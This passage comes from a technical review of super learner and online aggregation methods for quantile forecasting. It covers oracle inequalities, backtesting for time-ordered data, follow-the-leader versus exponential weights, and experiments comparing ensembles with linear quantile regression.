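| 1,000 | 0.070 | 0.81 | 1.10 |
| 10,000 | 0.022 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| 100,000 | 0.0070 | 0.034 | 0.011 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0022 | 0.010 | 0.0011 |

The fast-rate bound becomes tighter than the bound from the simple proof at about 250,000 held-out points. Below that, the simple bound is tighter despite its worse rate, because its constants are much smaller. The theory describes how the extra loss from selection shrinks as the held-out set grows, but its constants are not a sound basis for deciding how many points to hold out.

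Steinwart and Christmann also give a case in which selection by held-out pinball loss keeps a fast rate. Their method is a support vector machine for quantiles, which fits a smooth function by minimising the pinball loss plus λ times a measure of roughness. The best λ depends on unknown properties of the data. They train on half of the data with each λ from a fine grid, and keep the λ with the lowest pinball loss on the other half. The selected model converges at the same rate as if the best λ had been known in advance. If the true quantile function of a single input has two derivatives, the density condition holds with type 2 and the method matches that smoothness, the excess risk shrinks like n^(−0.8) and the distance from the true quantile like n^(−0.4). A bound of order log(n)/√n on the excess risk added by selection would be too loose to prove these rates.

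Susmann and Chambaz's theorem for independent data does without the density condition, and so has the slower rate.

### When a correct parametric model is in the library

Susmann and Chambaz describe the super learner as asymptotically equivalent to the best candidate. For excess risk, their theorem shows this only if the oracle's excess risk shrinks more slowly than log(n)/√n. Wu and Benkeser treat both cases for the Huber loss. If the oracle's risk is large compared with log(n)/√n, the ratio of the super learner's risk to the oracle's tends to one. If not, the theorem shows only that the super learner's risk is of order log(n)/√n. Wu and Benkeser's ratio uses total risk, including noise, so it is less demanding than a ratio of excess risks and has the weakness already noted in Lu and Su's result for jackknife weights.

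Flexible methods often learn slowly enough to meet the condition, especially with many inputs. A correct parametric model learns much faster. If the true quantile really is linear in the inputs and the errors have the same distribution everywhere, the excess risk of linear quantile regression is about

τ(1 − τ) r / (2 f n),

where r is the number of coefficients and f the density of the errors at their τ quantile. With five coefficients, the bakery's density of 0.5 and n = 10,000, this is 0.000045. At the same n, log(n)/√n is 0.092, about 2,000 times as much, and that is before any constants. So the guarantee is weakest in the very case where one candidate is exactly right.

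The fast rate mostly fixes this. In *The state learner*, Munch and Gerds (2024) prove a fast-rate inequality for survival analysis. Their loss is built from squared errors, for which the fast rate needs no density condition. If the best candidate's excess risk shrinks like n^(−a) with a below 1, the selector achieves the same rate. If a = 1, as with a correct parametric model, the bound for the selector is log(n)/n. This is larger by only a logarithmic factor, but that factor keeps the bound from showing that the ratio of the selector's excess risk to the best candidate's tends to one.

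Better proofs would not remove this limitation. Suppose the library contains the correct linear model and a second one with Δ unnecessary inputs. For large n, the larger model's excess risk is higher by τ(1 − τ)Δ/(2fn), and the difference between the two models' cross-validated losses has a standard deviation of about τ(1 − τ)√Δ/(fn). Both quantities shrink like 1/n, so the gap in risk stays at about √Δ/2 standard deviations, which is 1.1 with five unnecessary inputs and 0.5 with one. The probability of picking the larger model therefore doesn't tend to zero as n grows.

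However, the wrong choice increases the loss only slightly. With five unnecessary inputs and 10,000 points, it adds 0.000045 to a loss of about 0.09, or 0.05%.

### From one candidate to weights

The theorem extends to the weighted ensemble if every set of weights on a grid is treated as a candidate, as in the 2007 super learner paper. Susmann and Chambaz require the number of grid points to grow at most polynomially with n. With K candidates and weights in steps of 1/n, there are at most (n + 1)^(K−1) points, so the condition holds when K is fixed. The linear program searches all weights instead of a grid, but this makes little difference. If the forecasts lie between −1 and 1, rounding the weights to the grid changes the combined forecast by at most K/(2n), and the pinball loss changes by no more than that.

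Wu and Benkeser point out that the number of grid points can grow exponentially with the number of candidates. If the library grows with the sample size n, the theorem could therefore cover a discrete selector choosing among n² candidates but not a weighted ensemble of even √n candidates.

The simple proof puts a number on the extra cost of choosing weights. With 1,000 held-out points and steps of 0.01, the bounds on the average cost are as follows:

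| Candidates | Choosing one | Sets of weights on the grid | Choosing weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.051 | 4.6 million | 0.16 |
| 20 | 0.070 | about 5 × 10²¹ | 0.28 |

By this measure, the penalty for choosing weights is three to four times as large as for choosing a single candidate. In return, the oracle becomes the best blend, which is at least as good as the best single candidate. Whether this justifies the larger penalty depends on how much the candidates' errors offset each other, which the theorem does not cover. The union bound also overstates the penalty, because it counts neighbouring blends separately even though their losses are almost identical.

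### Learned meta-learners

In *Theoretical Guarantees of Learning Ensembling Strategies with Applications to Time Series Forecasting*, Hasson, Maddix and colleagues (2023) avoid the grid by training the meta-learner on separate data. They split the data into three parts. They train the candidates on the first part and several meta-learners on the candidates' predictions for the second. The meta-learners may differ, for instance, in how strongly they penalise uneven weights. They use the third part, which has n1 points, only to choose among the trained meta-learners.

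The proof takes one step. A meta-learner together with its candidates is a procedure that turns the first two parts of the data into a predictor, so it is itself an ordinary candidate, and an oracle inequality applies to it directly. The older inequalities assumed that the order of the training points doesn't matter. Here the order determines which points train the candidates and which train the meta-learner, so Hasson and colleagues first had to check that the proof of the oracle inequality works without that assumption, and it does, essentially unchanged.

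The new theorem reduces the logarithmic term in the remainder. Suppose an analyst has one meta-learner and wants a guarantee that it will not do much worse than the best of m candidates. The term is log(1 + G + m) with the grid approach, where G is the number of grid points, and log(2 + m) with the new theorem. With 20 candidates and grid steps of 0.01, it falls from about 50 to 3.1.

The grid result compares the chosen weights with the best weights on the grid, whereas the theorem of Hasson and colleagues compares the chosen procedure with the other trained procedures on the list, none of which need have weights near the best. The theorem also requires separate data for training the meta-learner and for choosing it, which leaves less for each. It does support the advice of Phillips and colleagues to enter the weighted ensemble as one more candidate and score it in an outer round. By the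 simple proof, adding the ensemble to a library of 20 raises the selection penalty from 0.0697 to 0.0702.

The meta-learners may also form a continuous family, such as one for every penalty strength. The theorem then requires that a small change in the tuning parameters never changes the loss by much, and it replaces the number of meta-learners with a covering number, the number of small balls needed to cover all the parameter values. The logarithm of the covering number grows like the number of tuning parameters times log n1, so tuning four penalties adds little to the bound compared with choosing hundreds of weights on the same points.

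The printed version of the theorem contains an error. Its proof starts from a lemma in the appendix that bounds the risk of the chosen procedure by (1 + 2δ) times that of the best one, plus two terms, each multiplied by 1/√n1. The next step bounds those two terms correctly for a finite family, but the final bound omits the factor 1/√n1. As a result, the main part of the printed remainder has n1^(1/p − 1/2) in the denominator instead of n1^(1/p). Some factors of 1 + δ are also missing. With all these factors restored, the remainder for a finite family is the one that van der Vaart and colleagues proved.

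The printed remainder is about √n1 times too large, so the theorem remains true for any realistic n1 but is much weaker than its proof allows. In the example with K = 20, n1 = 1,000 and δ = 0.1, the printed remainder is 44 instead of 1.69. The error also prevents the theorem from giving a convergence rate. With p = 2 and δ = 1/√n, the corrected remainder shrinks like log(n)/√n, while the printed one grows like log(n). Hasson and colleagues describe the remainder as o(n1), which means only that it grows more slowly than n1 and is useless as a guarantee, whereas the corrected remainder tends to zero.

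The theorem also requires independent data points, but Hasson and colleagues wanted to use it for time series. They acknowledge that it does not apply directly and use it only to motivate their forecasting method.

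## Choosing when data arrive in time order

The inequalities above assume independent data points, which forecasters rarely have. Today's demand, for example, resembles yesterday's, and a forecast for tomorrow can use only past data. The forecaster can keep the pinball loss, the candidates and the table of held-out predictions, but needs to hold out data differently.

### Why shuffled folds pick the wrong candidate

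Suppose the bakery orders flour a week ahead and wants to forecast the median of demand seven days from now. Demand is normal with mean 100 and standard deviation 20, and the correlation between demand on two days that are d days apart is 0.8^d. Candidate A always forecasts 100. Candidate B forecasts the sales of the nearest day in its training data.

| | Loss in ten shuffled folds | Loss in use |
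|---|---|---|
| A, always 100 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| B, copies the nearest day | 5.1 | 10.0 |

With shuffled folds, the day before or after a test day is in the training data 99% of the time, so B copies a very similar day. In use, the most recent day in B's training data is a week old, and B does worse than the constant. Shuffled folds therefore pick the wrong candidate, and more data would not help.

Shuffling causes leakage in hourly solar data too. As *Explainable AI for Solar PV Power Forecasting* (2026) explains, the weather changes little from one hour to the next, so after shuffling, many training hours are almost identical to the test hours. Preparing the data can also cause leakage. Neural networks for time series often train on short overlapping sequences, and cutting these sequences before splitting the data lets future values into the training set. *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting*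 (2025) compared ways of splitting the data for one such network. Ten-fold cross-validation was the most vulnerable, and in some set-ups the leak changed the measured error by more than 20%.

Using contiguous folds of unshuffled data removes most of the near-copies. But for every fold except the last, the model still trains on data from after the validation period, as *Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models* (2026) points out for a ship's fuel records. If demand is rising, the model has trained on both the earlier and the later level and only has to interpolate, whereas a real forecast has to extrapolate.

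### Backtest windows

The usual remedy is a backtest, also called rolling-origin evaluation. It goes like this:

1. Choose a first cut-off date and train every candidate on the data before it.
2. Forecast the stretch that follows, which is the backtest window, and record the pinball losses.
3. Move the cut-off forward, retrain, and repeat until the data run out.
4. Average each candidate's losses over all windows, then select one or fit the weights as before.

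*Machine Learning and ARIMA Model Averaging for Adaptive Public Health Forecasting* (2026) uses twelve cut-offs, each followed by a twelve-week validation block. Preprocessing and tuning also use only data from before the block. The study minimises a squared relative error, but the design works equally well with the pinball loss. Five candidates and twelve cut-offs take 60 fits, about as many as ten-fold cross-validation. If the twelve blocks do not overlap, they cover 144 weeks, with only about seven outcomes above the 0.95 quantile.

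The forecasts in the backtest should have the same lead time as the forecasts that will be used. A bakery that orders a week ahead has to score week-ahead forecasts, because the best candidate for tomorrow may be a poor one for next week.

Early windows train on less data than later ones, which favours simple candidates and makes it hard to tell how much of the difference between a backtest and shuffled folds comes from leakage. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) separates leakage from the effect of training set size with a control that uses training sets of the same sizes as the backtest but in shuffled order. The backtest and the shuffled folds agreed on foreign exchange data, where past values barely help predict future ones, which suggests the test does not find leakage where there is none. The study measured classification accuracy, so it does not give the size of the effect for quantiles.

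### The online selector

In the limit, each backtest window is a single time step and every candidate retrains at every step. This gives the online selector of Susmann and Chambaz. Let q_ks be candidate k's forecast for day s, trained only on the days before s. After t days the candidate's score is

H_k(t) = (1/t) Σ_{s≤t} ρ_τ(y_s − q_ks),

where ρ_τ is again the pinball loss of outcome minus forecast. For day t + 1, the discrete version uses the candidate with the lowest score, retrained on all t days. The weighted version finds the non-negative weights, summing to one, that would have given the lowest average loss over the same t days. If several series arrive together, such as one per shop, the score also averages over the series.

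Each day adds one row to the table of predictions and leaves the old rows unchanged. Retraining five candidates daily for a year takes 1,825 fits, though a forecaster who already retrains daily would run most of these anyway. The weighted version also requires solving a new optimisation problem each day.

Benkeser and colleagues published a theory of online super learning in 2018. Ecoto, Bibaut and Chambaz (2021) generalised it in *One-step ahead sequential Super Learning from short times series* to predict the cost of natural disasters for a French reinsurer that had few years of data but many observations in each year. Their oracle inequality is the basis of the quantile version.

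### What the second theorem guarantees

For dependent data, the risk of a candidate needs a new definition. Take each past day's expected loss, given everything known the day before, and average it over the t days. Call this R_k(t). The score H_k(t) is its estimate, and the oracle is the candidate with the lowest R_k(t). Susmann and Chambaz's second theorem states that, for large t, the expected excess risk of the selected candidate is at most that of the oracle plus a term of order log(log t)/√t. The assumptions are as follows:

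- The function that turns inputs into the conditional quantile is the same at every time and in every series. This is the stationarity assumption, and the most important one.
- As in the theorem for independent data, outcomes and forecasts are bounded, the true quantile is unique and the number of candidates grows at most polynomially.
- The inputs have the same set of possible values at every time and in every series.
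- Given its own current inputs, a series' outcome does not depend on the current inputs of the other series.
- Enough outcomes fall near the quantile on both sides, given the past, with constants that hold at every step.

Demand can vary without violating stationarity. The bakery can sell twice as much in December, as long as the date is an input and December affects demand the same way each year. If a supermarket opens next door and no input records it, the same inputs lead to a different quantile and the assumption fails.

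Ecoto and colleagues' inequality also requires the same function to be optimal given the entire past, but the assumptions as printed do not ensure this. If yesterday's forecast error helps to predict today's demand, the inputs must include that error.

### The rate, and a simpler bound

The stated rate does not follow from the proof in the preprint. The inequality of Ecoto and colleagues contains log(2KN), where K is the number of candidates and N is a number of layers in the proof, between 3 log t and 4 log t. The proof therefore ends with a term of order

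log(8K log t)/√t.

If K is fixed, this rate is log(log t)/√t, as stated. If K grows like t^a, log(8K log t) is about a log t, and the rate is log(t)/√t, as in the theorem for independent data. At t = 10,000, log(log t) is 2.2, but log(8K log t) is 7.3 with 20 candidates and 13.5 with 10,000.

A better proof is unlikely to restore the stated rate of log(log t)/√t for a growing library. If t candidates are all about equally far from the true quantile but wrong on different days, the luckiest one's score falls below its risk by about √(2 log t) standard errors, each of order 1/√t. Chance differences in score can therefore outweigh a real difference in risk of order √(log t / t), which is larger than the stated rate.

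The density condition gains nothing in this rate either. With δ fixed, the remainder in the inequality shrinks like 1/t^(1/(2−β)) apart from logarithms. Here β, between 0 and 1, is the exponent called ϑ in the previous section, so the rate can approach 1/t. But Susmann and Chambaz set δ = 1/√t to remove the factor 1 + 2δ. The remainder contains 1/δ^β, which becomes t^(β/2), and

(t^(β/2) / t)^(1/(2−β)) = 1/√t

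for every β. The faster rate survives only for a forecaster who accepts a bound slightly above the oracle's excess risk.

The simple proof from the previous section does at least as well under much weaker assumptions. The difference H_k(t) − R_k(t) is an average of t daily surprises, and each one has expected value zero given the past. Hoeffding's inequality also holds for sums of this kind, in a version named after Azuma, so the rest of the proof goes through with t in place of n1. With 95% probability,

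R_chosen(t) ≤ R_best(t) + 2B √( log(2K/0.05) / (2t) ),

where B is again the largest possible loss. For 20 candidates, 1,000 days and B = 1.8, the extra term is 0.21, as it was for 1,000 independent points. The rate is √(log K / t), which beats the theorem's rate for any K, and the argument requires neither stationarity nor the density condition.

This is weaker than it sounds because of how risk is defined. R_chosen(t) is the average loss that today's choice would have had if the bakery had used it from the start. It is not the loss of the forecasts the bakery issued while switching between candidates, nor the expected loss tomorrow. The same limitation applies to Susmann and Chambaz's theorem. Stationarity matters mostly because it gives a reason to expect a candidate that did well in the past to do well in the future.

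### Follow-the-leader

Researchers in online learning study the same problem without assuming any probability distribution. They call the candidates experts and measure regret, which is the forecaster's total loss minus that of the best single candidate. Susmann and Chambaz acknowledge that their online selector is identical to follow-the-leader, a rule that online learning researchers know well and mostly distrust.

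The following sequence shows why. Let τ = 0.5, so the loss is half the absolute error. On day 1 the selector has no record, so it averages the two candidates.

| Day | Demand | A | B | Loss of A | Loss of B | Total A | Total B | Selector uses | Its loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 110 | 90 | 15 | 5 | 15 | 5 | average | 10 |
| 2 | 120 | 120 | 80 | 0 | 20 | 15 | 25 | B | 20 |
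| 3 | 80 | 120 | 80 | 20 | 0 | 35 | 25 | A | 20 |
| 4 | 120 | 120 | 80 | 0 | 20 | 35 | 45 | B | 20 |
| 5 | 80 | 120 | 80 | 20 | 0 | 55 | 45 | A | 20 |

From day 2, the leader is always the candidate about to fail. If the pattern continues for 100 days, the selector's total loss is 1,990, against 995 for A, 1,005 for B and 1,000 for the plain average. The weighted version fails in the same way because demand never falls strictly between the two forecasts. The loss is therefore linear in the weight, and the best weight in hindsight is always zero or one.

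De Rooij, van Erven and colleagues (2013), in *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must*, use a similar pair of loss sequences, on which the regret after T rounds is about T/2. They also show that if the losses lie between 0 and 1, follow-the-leader's regret is at most the number of times that one candidate overtakes another. When the losses are independent draws and one candidate is better on average, overtaking happens only finitely often. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) describes follow-the-leader as optimal for such data, and proves that an opponent can defeat any deterministic rule that picks one option at a time. Blending avoids this problem because a blend's pinball loss is never more than the weighted average of its candidates' losses.

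Susmann and Chambaz argue that stationarity rules out the adversarial cases. It rules out the example in the table above if the inputs contain no sign of whether demand will be 80 or 120, since the median then changes every day. But suppose demand is 120 on rainy days and 80 on dry ones, rain is an input, and the weather alternates. The function from weather to median demand never changes, yet the selector still picks the wrong candidate every day. This doesn't violate the theorem's inequality, because after 100 days the selector chooses A, whose average past loss of 9.95 is the lowest in the library, even though the bakery's own forecasts had an average daily loss of 19.9.

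Real data rarely alternate this regularly. Random variation in the losses usually gives one candidate a clear lead, and the switching stops. The risk is greatest when two candidates are nearly tied and perform well under different conditions.

### Exponential weights and Bernstein online aggregation

Exponentially weighted averaging (EWA), also called Hedge, moves the weights gradually. It starts with equal weights and, after each day's loss ℓ_k, sets

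new w_k = w_k exp(−η ℓ_k) / Σ_j w_j exp(−η ℓ_j).

The learning rate η sets the speed. As η approaches zero the weights stay equal, and as it grows without limit EWA turns into follow-the-leader. For losses between 0 and 1, de Rooij and colleagues derive the bound

regret ≤ log(K)/η + ηT/8.

The first term is the extra loss from learning slowly, and the second is the extra loss from reacting to noise. Setting η = √(8 log K / T) minimizes the bound at √(T log K / 2), or √(log K / (2T)) per day. This bound holds for every sequence.

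In the example, the largest loss is 20, so η is 0.235/20 = 0.0118 for 100 days. The weight on A moves between 0.47 and 0.53, and the total loss is 1,058, which is 63 more than A's total and within the bound of 118. On easy data, follow-the-leader does better because it settles on the best candidate while EWA keeps some weight on worse ones. De Rooij and colleagues propose the FlipFlop rule, which alternates between the two approaches and has regret at most a constant multiple of the better one's.

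This EWA is designed to do nearly as well as the best single candidate. To do nearly as well as the best fixed blend, a standard trick is to replace each candidate's loss with its forecast multiplied by the slope of the pinball loss at the blend's forecast. The slope is −τ if the blend was too low and 1 − τ otherwise. When the blend is too low, the candidates with the highest forecasts therefore gain weight, even if they overshot, because they pull the blend up.

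Bernstein online aggregation (BOA) adds a second-order term. Wintenberger (2014), in *Optimal learning with Bernstein Online Aggregation*, lets d_k be candidate k's loss minus the weighted average loss of all candidates, and multiplies each weight by

exp(−η d_k (1 + η d_k))

before rescaling the weights to sum to one. If a candidate's loss is above the average one day and below it by the same amount the next, the first-order parts cancel and the squared parts lower its weight. In the adaptive version each candidate has its own learning rate, which falls as its d_k² accumulate, so the forecaster has nothing to tune. The price is a factor that grows like log(log n).

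The squared term matters for quantiles because exponential weights reach their fastest rates with losses that are curved in a certain way, and the pinball loss consists of two straight lines. Its expected value is curved, however, because the slope, F(q) − τ, rises at a rate equal to the density of the outcome at q. *CRPS Learning* uses this to prove that BOA, run separately at each level, almost attains the fast rate of log(K)/t against the best candidate if the density given the past stays above a fixed minimum. Without that condition, the rate against the best blend is about √(log K / t). Wintenberger's bounds hold for dependent data and apply to the forecasts that are issued. In that respect they are stronger than the oracle inequality for the online selector.

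### Pinball losses in two experiments

Susmann and Chambaz compared the online super learner with EWA and BOA, both with automatically tuned learning rates. In the simulation, the outcome depends on a few random inputs plus an error that follows an autoregressive process: each error is ρ times the previous one plus new noise. The candidates trained once, on the first 1,000 steps, and the three methods then updated their weights over the next 1,000. The average pinball losses at two of the seven quantile levels were as follows:

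| ρ | Super learner, τ = 0.5 | EWA | BOA | Super learner, τ = 0.95 | EWA | BOA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.038 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.039 | 0.041 | 0.041 |
| 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.047 | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.083 | 0.078 | 0.082 |

For ρ up to 0.9, the super learner had the lowest loss, or tied for it, at all seven levels. At ρ = 0.99, EWA had the lowest loss at all seven, probably because consecutive errors are then nearly identical. For estimating an average, n autoregressive values carry about as much information as n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ) independent ones, so 1,000 steps are equivalent to about 53 independent values at ρ = 0.9 and only five at ρ = 0.99. With so little information, weights chosen to minimize past loss fit a few chance errors, while EWA stays closer to equal weights. When ρ is above zero,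 the simulation also fails to meet the theorem's conditions, because the previous error helps to predict the outcome and is not an input.

The second experiment used real data. The task was to forecast the sunlight reaching the ground at 1 p.m. on the next day at seven sites in the United States. The inputs were 50 runs of a European weather model, the angle of the sun and the previous day's sunlight. The library had six candidates, two of them linear quantile regressions with different inputs. They trained on 2017 to 2019 and retrained every day through 2020. These are the pinball losses averaged over the seven sites, with the number of sites where the super learner had the lowest loss or tied for it:

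| τ | Super learner | EWA | BOA | Sites where the super learner was best or tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 6.85 | 7.16 | 6.98 | 3 |
| 0.05 | 10.81 | 11.34 | 10.90 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 16.06 | 16.51 | 16.43 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 28.10 | 28.23 | 27.97 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 12.11 | 12.58 | 12.35 | 5 |
| 0.95 | 7.38 | 7.44 | 7.53 | 4 |
| 0.975 | 4.62 | 4.57 | 4.63 | 4 |

The super learner was best or tied in 30 of the 49 combinations of site and level, BOA in 14 and EWA in nine. BOA did best at the median and EWA at the highest level. The differences are mostly 1% to 5%, and in the tails they depend on very few days. One year has about nine days above the 0.975 quantile, so a single day can decide which method ranks first at a site. In the simulation, the super learner's prediction intervals contained the outcome less often than those of EWA and BOA.

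The fitted weights varied by site and by level. Boosted trees generally had more weight at τ = 0.1 and 0.9 than at the median, and no candidate dominated. Susmann and Chambaz report losses only for the three combination methods in these two experiments, so we cannot tell from them how much any method gained over the best single candidate.

### When the best candidate changes

Neither experiment included a deliberate change in the relation between inputs and outcome. Such changes, known as drift, are common. During a 2024 energy forecasting contest, solar capacity in the target region grew, so the same weather produced more power than in the training data. *A Hybrid Strategy for Aggregated Probabilistic Forecasting and Energy Trading in HEFTCom2024* (2025) describes an added model that corrected the solar forecasts as new data came in.

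Drift is a problem for follow-the-leader and for plain EWA and BOA because these methods are designed to do nearly as well as the best fixed candidate or blend, not the best sequence of candidates. *Contribution of expert aggregation to temperature prediction part i* (2025) combined temperature forecasts that included some quantiles of a weather ensemble. In mid-December at Chamonix, in the French Alps, the ensemble's 0.1 and 0.3 quantiles were the only good forecasts, but their weights stayed near zero because they had done badly before.

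The delay is easy to compute. Suppose candidate B loses one loaf a day more than A for 200 days, and then one loaf a day less. Under EWA the ratio of their weights depends only on the difference in total loss, so B needs another 200 days to regain equal weight, whatever the learning rate. Follow-the-leader also waits 200 days. There are two common remedies:

- **A minimum weight.** *Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series* (2026) guarantees every candidate a small share of the weight. If that share is 1% and η is 0.1 per loaf, B needs at most 46 days, because the odds of 99 to 1 fall by a factor of exp(0.1) each day.
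- **Discounting.** The forecaster multiplies all past losses by a factor slightly below one each day. With a factor of 0.98, the difference between A and B never exceeds 50 loaves, and B catches up in about 34 days. *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* describes a 2024 method by Bernaciak and Griffin in which the rate of discounting can itself change over time.

A minimum weight and a discount factor can both reduce accuracy when nothing drifts. The minimum weight keeps poor candidates in the blend. A discount factor of 0.98 gives an effective memory of about 50 days, in which only two or three outcomes should exceed the 0.95 quantile. Tail forecasts therefore need a longer memory than median forecasts, so there is reason to set the discount separately at each quantile level.

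Recent work on quantiles has mostly updated the weights separately at each level. *Probabilistic Prediction Markets with Intermittent Contributions* (2025) uses a different linear combination at each level. After each outcome, gradient descent raises the weight on each forecast q_k in proportion to τ q_k if the blend was too low, and lowers it in proportion to (1 − τ) q_k if the blend was too high. Sorting at every step removes any crossing, and the updates use the sorted forecasts. One of the two algorithms in *Online Quantile Omniprediction for Proper Losses* (2026) runs Hedge at each level and then combines the results.

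The measured gains from adapting the weights are modest so far. In *Forecasting Oil Prices Across the Distribution*, weights based on recent performance at each quantile level and horizon gave small improvements over fixed weights between 2008 and early 2025. With the best of its predictors, the adaptive combination's pinball loss was 13% to 16% below the volatility model's at τ = 0.1, but within 2% of it at τ = 0.9.

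All of these methods react more slowly when lead times are longer. The loss of a forecast made H periods ahead becomes known only H periods later, as *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026) stresses. If a bakery orders a week ahead and discovers on Monday that a candidate has become inaccurate, it has already made the next six days' forecasts with the old weights.

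## Measured against plain quantile regression

Linear quantile regression takes one fit per quantile level, while an ensemble of five candidates takes up to 55. The oracle inequalities don't show whether the extra fits are worthwhile, because they compare the chosen forecast only with the best one the library could have produced. Experiments are needed to measure how much the pinball loss falls in practice.

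### Rival, candidate and meta-learner

Published comparisons use linear quantile regression in three roles. It can be a baseline, trained on the inputs alone and compared with the finished ensemble. For the bakery, that would be a single regression of sales on weekday, price and weather. It can also be a candidate in the library, alongside the forests and boosted trees, with a weight based on its out-of-fold predictions. Finally, it can be the meta-learner, which takes the other candidates' forecasts as its inputs, as in quantile regression averaging (QRA).

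Results for one role are weak evidence about the others. An ensemble that beats plain quantile regression as a rival is worth the extra work. Beating QRA shows only that there is a better way to combine the same forecasts, since QRA's inputs already include forecasts from boosted trees and neural networks. Including linear quantile regression in the library partly protects the ensemble from doing worse than that model, because it can get all the weight if no other candidate helps.

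Susmann and Chambaz test plain quantile regression both as a competitor to the cross-validated method and as one of its candidates. Fakoor and colleagues run a much larger benchmark but use quantile regression only as a meta-learner.

### A simulation with a large gap

In their 2023 preprint, Susmann and Chambaz simulate independent data with five inputs, each uniform between 0 and 1, and the outcome

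Y = sin(2X₁) + |X₂| − 0.5 X₁X₃ + |X₄| + noise,

where the noise is normal and written as N(0, 0.1). The fifth input has no effect. They train on 250, 500 or 1,000 points, measure the loss on 1,000 new ones, and average over 50 repetitions. The library holds linear quantile regression and the four flexible methods from the typical library described at the start. These are the pinball losses with 1,000 training points:

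| Method | τ = 0.025 | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.9 | τ = 0.975 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear quantile regression | 0.055 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.054 |
| Quantile neural network | 0.039 | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.038 |
| Quantile additive model | 0.029 | 0.088 | 0.27 | 0.088 | 0.029 |
| Quantile forest | 0.051 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.054 |
| Boosted trees | 0.038 | 0.064 | 0.092 | 0.063 | 0.040 |
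| Super learner | 0.024 | 0.057 | 0.092 | 0.058 | 0.027 |

The super learner had the lowest loss, or tied for it, at all seven levels and all three sample sizes. Its loss was 77% lower than linear quantile regression's at the median and about 50% lower in the tails. Most of that gain comes from including a flexible candidate. At the median, boosted trees alone did as well as the super learner. Combining candidates helped more at the outer levels, where the super learner's loss was 7% to 24% lower than the best single candidate's.

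More data hardly helped the linear method, whose median loss was 0.41 with 250 points and 0.40 with 1,000. Over the same range, the loss for boosted trees fell from 0.16 to 0.092. This usually happens when a model is too rigid for the data. The linear method soon finds the best straight line, and more data can't improve on it.

### The numbers do not fit the formula

A loss of 0.40 is impossible for a sensible forecast under the stated design. The loss at the median is half the absolute error, so a forecaster who ignores the inputs and always gives the median of Y has a loss of at most half the standard deviation of Y, which can be calculated from the formula. Between 0 and 1, |X₂| and |X₄| equal X₂ and X₄, and each contributes 1/12 to the variance. The terms with X₁ contribute 0.065. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the total variance is 0.24 and the standard deviation is 0.49,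 so this forecaster's loss is at most 0.25.

Linear quantile regression should do far better than that. The formula is linear in X₂ and X₄. A straight line captures most of the rise in sin(2X₁), leaving an unexplained variance of 0.014, and the product X₁X₃ adds another 0.002. With the noise included, the residual standard deviation is 0.16, so the loss is at most 0.08 and probably about 0.06.

N(0, 0.1) could also mean a variance of 0.1, so the table gives the approximate median loss under both readings, treating the total error as normal.

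| Forecast | Noise s.d. 0.1 | Noise variance 0.1 | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| True median | 0.040 | 0.126 | |
| Best additive model | 0.043 | 0.127 | 0.27 |
| Best linear model | 0.064 | 0.136 | 0.40 |
| Best constant | 0.20 | 0.23 | |

Neither reading works. Under the first, the linear and additive models do worse than a constant. Estimation error can't explain that result, because fitting six coefficients to 1,000 points adds less than 1% to the loss. Under the second, no method could have an average loss below 0.126, but the reported loss for boosted trees is 0.092.

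The losses reported for linear quantile regression look as if they came from a different dataset. At all seven levels they are close to what normal errors would produce if their standard deviation were about 1, twice the spread of the entire outcome in the formula. The code may have drawn negative inputs, since the absolute values in the formula have no effect when all inputs are positive. But inputs ranging from −1 to 1 would raise the expected linear loss only to about 0.19.

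The online simulation in the same preprint also uses this formula, so when its errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), it should give much the same losses as the independent one. The super learner's losses agree at τ = 0.025 (0.023 online and 0.024 here) but not at the median (0.27 online and 0.092 here). A different noise level would not explain this gap, because it would have changed the tails as well.

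So the gap between 0.092 and 0.40 is not a reliable measure of what a super learner gains on this function. With the formula as printed, the linear method's expected loss would be 0.064, lower than the loss reported for boosted trees. The ranking may still be informative about the data the code actually generated, since every method was evaluated on the same test sets. It would then show that an ensemble can avoid a large loss when the true function is strongly curved and the library includes a method that can fit it.

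### Perovskites

The real data in the preprint are a better test. Perovskites are a family of crystals used in solar cells, and physicists calculate their properties with density functional theory, a slow computation based on quantum mechanics. The task is to predict the results of that computation for 1,453 materials from 56 inputs. One outcome is the formation energy, which is related to how stable the material is, and another is the bandgap, which affects how efficiently it turns light into power. The cross-validated losses for formation energy were as follows:

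| τ | Linear quantile regression | Boosted trees | Neural network | Super learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.017 | 0.024 | 0.020 | 0.012 |
| 0.05 | 0.026 | 0.037 | 0.024 | 0.021 |
| 0.1 | 0.042 | 0.049 | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| 0.5 | 0.094 | 0.078 | 0.079 | 0.065 |
| 0.9 | 0.044 | 0.055 | 0.036 | 0.035 |
| 0.95 | 0.027 | 0.042 | 0.026 | 0.021 |
| 0.975 | 0.017 | 0.029 | 0.015 | 0.015 |

The super learner's loss was 12% to 31% below that of linear quantile regression, a much more believable gain than the one in the simulation. Linear quantile regression still beat two kinds of forest at all seven levels, and it beat boosted trees at every level except the median.

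For the bandgap, the super learner was best or tied at six of the seven levels. Its loss at the median was 0.30, against 0.46 for the linear method, but boosted trees alone also had 0.30. At the two lowest levels, all the methods had nearly the same loss. The forests' losses at τ = 0.025, 0.05 and 0.1 were 0.043, 0.086 and 0.17, almost exactly proportional to τ. A forecast of zero for every material would produce this pattern, because a bandgap is never negative and the loss is then τ times the average gap. The low quantiles are probably at or near zero for most materials, so no method can gain much there.

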